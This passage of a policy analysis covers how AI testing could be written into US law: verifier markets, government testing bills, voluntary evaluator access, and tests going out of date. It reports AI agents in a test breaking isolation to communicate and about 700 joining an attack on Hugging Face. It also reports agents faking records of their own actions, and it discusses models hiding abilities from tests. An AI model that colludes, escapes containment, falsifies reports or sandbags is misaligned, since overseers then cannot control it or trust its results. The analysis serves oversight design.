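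Assigning verifiers to developers at random would discourage easy tests as well as false reports. Gujarat's auditors could not choose which pollutants to measure or what the limits were, so a lenient auditor had to falsify a number. A verifier of AI systems could be lenient without lying, by picking an easy test. If developers could not choose their verifier, verifiers would no longer win more business by picking easy tests.

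Re-checking an AI test would catch less than re-checking did in Gujarat, where engineers took a second sample at the same place and compared the two numbers. Repeating a verifier's hacking test with the same problems and token budget would give a similar score even if the test was far too easy, so the second assessor would need to design its own test.

The market for AI verifiers would also be much smaller. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the experiment's first year, while only a few AI developers may be large enough to need a verifier. With two or three verifiers, developers could easily guess which one they might get. Each verifier would need time to learn a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of several years for work of this kind.

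The factories' response points to a larger weakness in the bill. Honest audits reduced pollution mainly where the regulator was likely to punish it. A developer that can release a model despite a bad report might do little in response, like the factories just over the limit.

### Testing by government

A government agency that runs the test itself does not depend on a developer's fees. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part and hand over information such as code and model weights on request. A developer that released a system without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

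The Department of Energy runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Its experts can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, while a private company usually cannot lawfully hold the classified information needed to judge this. The same argument supports government tests for some biological and chemical risks.

However, the bill sets no pass mark. A developer would have to take part in the program to release a system, but could still release it after an alarming result. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

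The executive branch has meanwhile built a less formal system. President Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful models in June 2026, the same week Obernolte and Trahan released their first draft, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine these models for up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

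On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An analysis in Lawfare in October described the result as a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework. Without them, outsiders cannot tell which tests a model has to pass, or whether different companies face the same ones.

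In *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*, Whitford (2026) reports that Trahan called the present arrangement "ad hoc, opaque and blunt". The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last at most 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order. Before issuing a longer order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant test methods the department had published, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish any.

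A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government power over dangerous systems without requiring it to test them first. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only incidents outside structured testing, and the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, began during such a test.

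### Access that developers grant voluntarily

While Congress debates these bills, two developers have let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

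In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

A delay matters most just before a release. If an evaluator finds a serious problem on Monday and the model comes out on Friday, a report published a month later cannot help customers or officials decide whether to object. Redactions can remove details that make a test report useful, such as the token budget. The FRONTIER Act would also let a developer redact reports, but only for listed reasons such as trade secrets and security, and the Under Secretary could review a redaction that seemed too broad.

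Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff may see as much as those examiners do, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or end their access, and their agency can order changes. METR also works with both companies, which lets it compare them, but it would have a lot to lose if either became unhappy with its reports.

### Capacity, secrecy, capture and cost

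| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who chooses the assessor | Who learns of a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Developer | The public, through the developer's summary |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | Verifier, under an approved plan | Developer | The government at once, the public in a redacted report |
| Gujarat's reformed audits | The state | Random draw | The regulator |
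| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | The government and the developer |
| OpenAI's access agreements | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Developer | The developer first, the public after any redaction or delay |

Developers have the most capacity to test models, because their staff know the models and can test them throughout training. A verifier would have to recruit from the same small group of experts and might lose them to the companies it assesses. A supporter at the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Capitol Releases, thinks outside evaluation could still quickly build more capacity than the executive branch can improvise.

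This process might be too slow. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would have a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed to hire one. If the rules took the full 180 days, developers could wait about a year and a half before hiring one, and the first report could come up to six months later.

Government testing needs money and specialists. According to ArcaMax, the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years, plus license fees, for the federal AI standards center. It would also have let the center pay technical experts more than usual. The $100 million is about 3% of the $3.3 billion a year that a developer must average to meet the bill's highest spending threshold. The July bill authorizes no comparable sum. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a public body can do this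 work well. Its research revealed how much small token budgets understated models' hacking abilities.

The computing for a test often costs little. At the Institute's average of about $10 for a run with a 50-million-token limit, ten attempts at each of 80 problems would cost about $8,000. Experts' time and studies with human participants cost more. The industry has complained mainly about intrusion. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a critic of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

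An agency that has to keep the test questions and the most dangerous answers secret could still publish its general method, the effort it allowed and the pass mark.

No arrangement removes the risk of capture, in which an assessor comes to serve the industry it checks. A verifier depends on fees, and officials often depend on the industry for information and may hope to work there later. Officials can also favor a national champion or punish a company for political reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence. These reports would help Congress notice if one lenient verifier had most of the clients.

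### Prospects in Congress

None of the three federal bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to U.S. House committees the day it was introduced, and in September Trahan was still asking them to take it up. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, will have to be reintroduced.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. On November 19 Trahan released a revised outline that would preserve state laws that are more protective, but no new bill text had appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under the revision, California could require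 a particular test in addition to the verifier's assessment.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, they would probably advance their own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan one. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure. On the December panel that Keith covered, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler did not expect one.

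## Keeping a legal test valid while AI systems change

The main objection to fixing tests by statute is that a test Congress wrote into law in 2027 would apply to models nobody has built yet and might reveal little about them.

### How quickly tests go out of date

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

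The index shows how a fixed threshold can become outdated, although it does not measure danger. If a legislature had decided in October 2025 to require extra testing for any model scoring above 20%, that threshold would have been eight times the best score at the time. By November 2026, three models had exceeded it, two of them with scores of about 21%.

METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measures models by their time horizon, defined here as the length of task that a model completes half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. If the trend held and a law took two years to write and bring into force, models' horizons would be about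 100 times as long when it took effect as when drafting began.

The report also includes a warning that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and METR's tests are a good example. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks by 34%, but few tasks in the set were too hard for the latest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described the new set as nearly saturated. Once a model solves most of the hardest tasks, the remaining ones give little evidence of its limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's range for one model's time horizon as 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and by November it was using new, harder tasks.

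Renewing a test can also change the apparent trend. With the January tasks, METR estimated that horizons since 2023 had doubled every 131 days, versus 165 days with the old ones. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legal threshold written in hours would therefore be harder to interpret than it looks.

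Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tidy test tasks exaggerate what AI can do. Naam estimates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes, while a projection from benchmark scores predicts the same success rate on tasks 33 times as long. But performance on real work is also changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' success rate on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

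### When every system passes, and when the danger moves

A test can become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Several current or recent models answer about 98% of China's plain content questions acceptably, so they would all clear a 90% pass mark on those questions.

If a test requires a low score, progress has the opposite effect and every model fails. If all new models solved more than 70 of the 80 hacking problems in the earlier example, a 10% limit would ban them all, and legislators would face pressure to raise it. The test would also no longer rank the models reliably. A model with a true success rate of 97% would solve about 78 of the 80 problems on average, and one with a rate of 99% would solve about 79. Chance could easily reverse that order, even though the second model fails a third as often.

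A test can also stop measuring the relevant danger while its scores still vary normally. For example, the 80 problems might measure one agent working alone when the threat has become many agents working together. Depp's *Certified Uncertain* describes how this happened in the July test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI meant to keep tens of thousands of agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Regulators may find this kind of failure harder to notice than every model scoring 100%, because a model that scores only 5% could have become dangerous in a group.

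### The case against writing test methods into law

Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that legislators cannot write perfect, permanent rules for AI because the technology is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act because it sets one public requirement and "does not freeze a single testing method into statute".

King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, expects today's criteria to become "at best quantitatively misguided and at worst non-applicable". Regulators may even need to stop concentrating on the model, because a customer's modifications could come to matter more. King thinks the bill would survive such a change, since Congress could replace the few parts that depend on today's technology. Australia's Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, similarly argued for regulating outcomes where possible and warned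 against "technology-specific approaches that can quickly become outdated" (quoted in Yoo (2026), *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*).

Depp, who writes for the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group, rejects official approval altogether. Depp argues that no finite set of tests can establish how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and update, so governments should not "turn a snapshot into a permission slip". Test records can also mislead. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that agents had faked records of their own actions in parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined.

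Depp wants testing to continue throughout a system's life. Developers would publish an argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and customers, auditors and insurers could challenge it. But these parties mainly protect their own interests, and a catastrophe would also harm people who never bought the product and have no contract to enforce.

Testing cannot prove that a model will never misbehave, as Depp points out, but a law can require something more modest, such as evidence that one version's failure rate is below a stated limit under stated conditions. Depp's own comparison with drug manufacturing supports this. American rules let drugmakers choose how to control production but require every batch to meet strength and purity specifications set in advance.

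Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar division for AI. A public authority would set the acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system must work. A separate statistical test would estimate the highest failure rate consistent with the data. The limit could stay the same while statistical methods improved, and anyone could repeat the test against that limit to confirm or overturn the certificate. The method covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, so it would suit a car's braking system better than the cyberattack example.

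### Keeping an old test as a minimum

Open-ended wording in a law does not guarantee that developers will use modern tests. If the law requires "adequate" methods and experts use five different ones, a developer can pick the weakest that anyone still defends. A strict verifier could object, but under the FRONTIER Act the developer chooses the verifier.

A law could instead name an older test as a minimum and also require newer evidence, since adding a compulsory test never makes it easier for an unsafe model to be certified.

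A bad result on an old test of dangerous abilities is still informative. A model that solves 30% of the hacking problems with only 2 million tokens per attempt has at least that much ability, even if the token budget is outdated. A good result is much weaker evidence of safety, because the model might solve more problems with a larger budget. The statute should therefore state that passing the minimum does not prove compliance. Otherwise, judges may treat the minimum as the whole requirement, as the trial judge did with the guidelines in *Hailu*.

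An old test can also fail systems that are no longer dangerous. If the security flaws in the practice networks have since been fixed in every real network, being able to exploit them is no use to an attacker. An agency would need the power to remove outdated problems from the test, and should have to publish its reasons.

### Legal tools for updating a test

The simplest approach is for the statute to name a dated document, such as a particular edition of a testing guide. Everyone can read exactly what the law requires, and nobody can change it quietly. But that edition stays in force until the legislature acts, even if the organization that wrote it has replaced it.

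A law can avoid that delay by adopting later revisions automatically, as Nevada did with its guidelines on brain death. The test then improves as soon as the experts agree, but it can also get weaker without a vote by the legislature. Companies also have a strong reason to seek seats on the committee that revises it.

"State of the art" clauses, like the one in the EU AI Act, don't depend on any one document, but nobody announces when an old method no longer meets the standard. A regulator could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a list of methods that no longer qualify, since experts may agree that a method is obsolete long before they agree on the best replacement.

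Legislators can also set the requirement in the statute and let an agency choose the tests, with a review every year. The public can comment on the agency's proposals, and courts can check whether they fit the statute. However, a federal rule often takes more than a year to write, and the agency can complete its yearly review without changing anything. The agency must also be able to tighten its rules as well as loosen them. King wants the Commerce Department to be able to lower the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold as well as raise it. King also proposes that the bill cover models that score high enough on benchmarks the department selects and updates.

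An expiry date on a legal test forces the agency to make a decision, but its effect depends on what happens if the agency misses the date. If no test applies afterwards, developers benefit from delay. The EU had a related problem when late technical standards contributed to the postponement of its high-risk rules. If the old test remains as a minimum and each new model needs individual approval until the agency acts, developers have a reason to want the agency to renew the test promptly. A measurement could also trigger the expiry. METR's notice about the 16-hour limit was in effect a finding that its tests had expired for the strongest models.

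### Limits on lawmaking by private bodies

Technical experts often work for private organizations, and constitutional law limits how much power a legislature can give those organizations. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set working hours that bound the others. The Court objected especially to giving such power to private parties whose interests might conflict with their competitors' interests. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it accepted a private company's role in running a fund for telephone and internet service because a federal agency kept the authority to make final decisions.

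Laws that automatically adopt new versions of an outside standard are particularly vulnerable to legal challenge. Pennsylvania once required doctors to assess injured workers under the "most recent edition" of a guide by the American Medical Association. The association had replaced the edition in use when the law passed, and the newer one could give a worker a different rating. In *Protz* (2017), the state's supreme court held that the legislature had given the association unlimited control over the rating formula. Legislators responded in 2018 by naming one edition. Courts in other states may still uphold the "most recent edition" wording.

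Federal agencies avoid the problem by adopting only the edition of a standard that they have approved, and the European Commission likewise cites a particular version of each technical standard. The FRONTIER Act would also keep an official in charge by requiring the Under Secretary to approve each verifier's plan. King traces the bill's approach to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. Official approval protects the public only if the official has enough time and expertise to reject a weak plan.

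### An example of a test renewed every year

In the cyberattack example, suppose a statute requires a model to solve fewer than 10% of realistic hacking problems by itself, given as much computing power as a well-funded attacker could afford. The developer must report every run. Each year an agency issues 80 published problems and 120 secret ones, and the 10% limit applies to each set separately.

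A model solves four of the 80 published problems (5%) and 24 of the 120 secret ones (20%), so it fails. If the two sets are equally hard, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The developer may have trained the model to do badly on the published problems. President Trump's June order is a precedent for keeping test problems secret, since it directs the government to create classified benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities.

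The reporting duty needs a definition of a run. A run could be any attempt at the official problems by a version the developer might release, even if the developer stops it early. The developer would register each run before starting it, so it could not file only the best of ten results. It could still practice in private on very similar problems, which is one reason to keep a set of problems secret.

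The agency would also have to decide how to treat refusals. Suppose a model solves six of the secret problems, refuses 60 and tries but fails to solve the other 54. If refusals count as failures, the model scores 5% and passes the safety test, but if they are left out, it scores 10% (6 of 60) and does not pass. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ranking of Claude Fable 5 depended heavily on how independent testers scored its refusals. An attacker may find a way around refusals, so the cautious choice is to leave them out of the score or to test a version of the model that does not refuse.

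Keeping questions secret requires cooperation from the developer, because the model normally runs on the developer's computers. According to the same article, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private test on Claude Fable 5 because a data-retention rule would have exposed the questions. The statute could require developers to delete the questions after the test, or let the agency run the model on its own machines.

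Running the test would be fairly quick and cheap. METR makes six attempts at each task and typically needs one to two weeks or more for an evaluation. Writing new problems would cost much more, and AI cannot yet take over that work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

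Renewing a test could weaken the law. Researchers usually replace a saturated test with a harder one, which makes sense for comparing models. But if the law requires models to score below a fixed limit on a test of dangerous abilities, a harder test lets a more dangerous model pass.

| | Score on the 2027 problems | Score on the harder 2028 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model released in 2027 | 9% | 3% |
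| Model released in 2028 | 27% | 9% |

The newer model solves three times as many problems as the older one on either set, yet each model passes the test used in its own year. To prevent this, the statute could require the problems to resemble real targets, such as networks defended as well as those of hospitals and power companies that year. The agency would run the same models on the old and new sets and publish both results. Models would still have to pass the old set until the agency found that its problems no longer resembled real targets.

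Even with these rules, the criterion could go out of date. If the main danger became models that coach human attackers, new test problems for models working alone would not measure it, and only the legislature could change the criterion. Legislators could therefore give the criterion its own expiry date, perhaps after three years. Keeping the problems secret would not help against a model that recognizes tests and hides its abilities, much as random laboratory testing would not have caught Volkswagen's software. An employee could also leak the problems, or Congress could cut the budget for writing new ones.

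Updating the test problems yearly might also be too slow, since METR's enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated within weeks. The agency could update them early if it knew that progress was speeding up, but companies hold much of the evidence for this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company's pace of development had roughly doubled. Anthropic redacted the most important data, saying they could help competitors. The statute would have to give the agency access to such data, even if the public could not see them.
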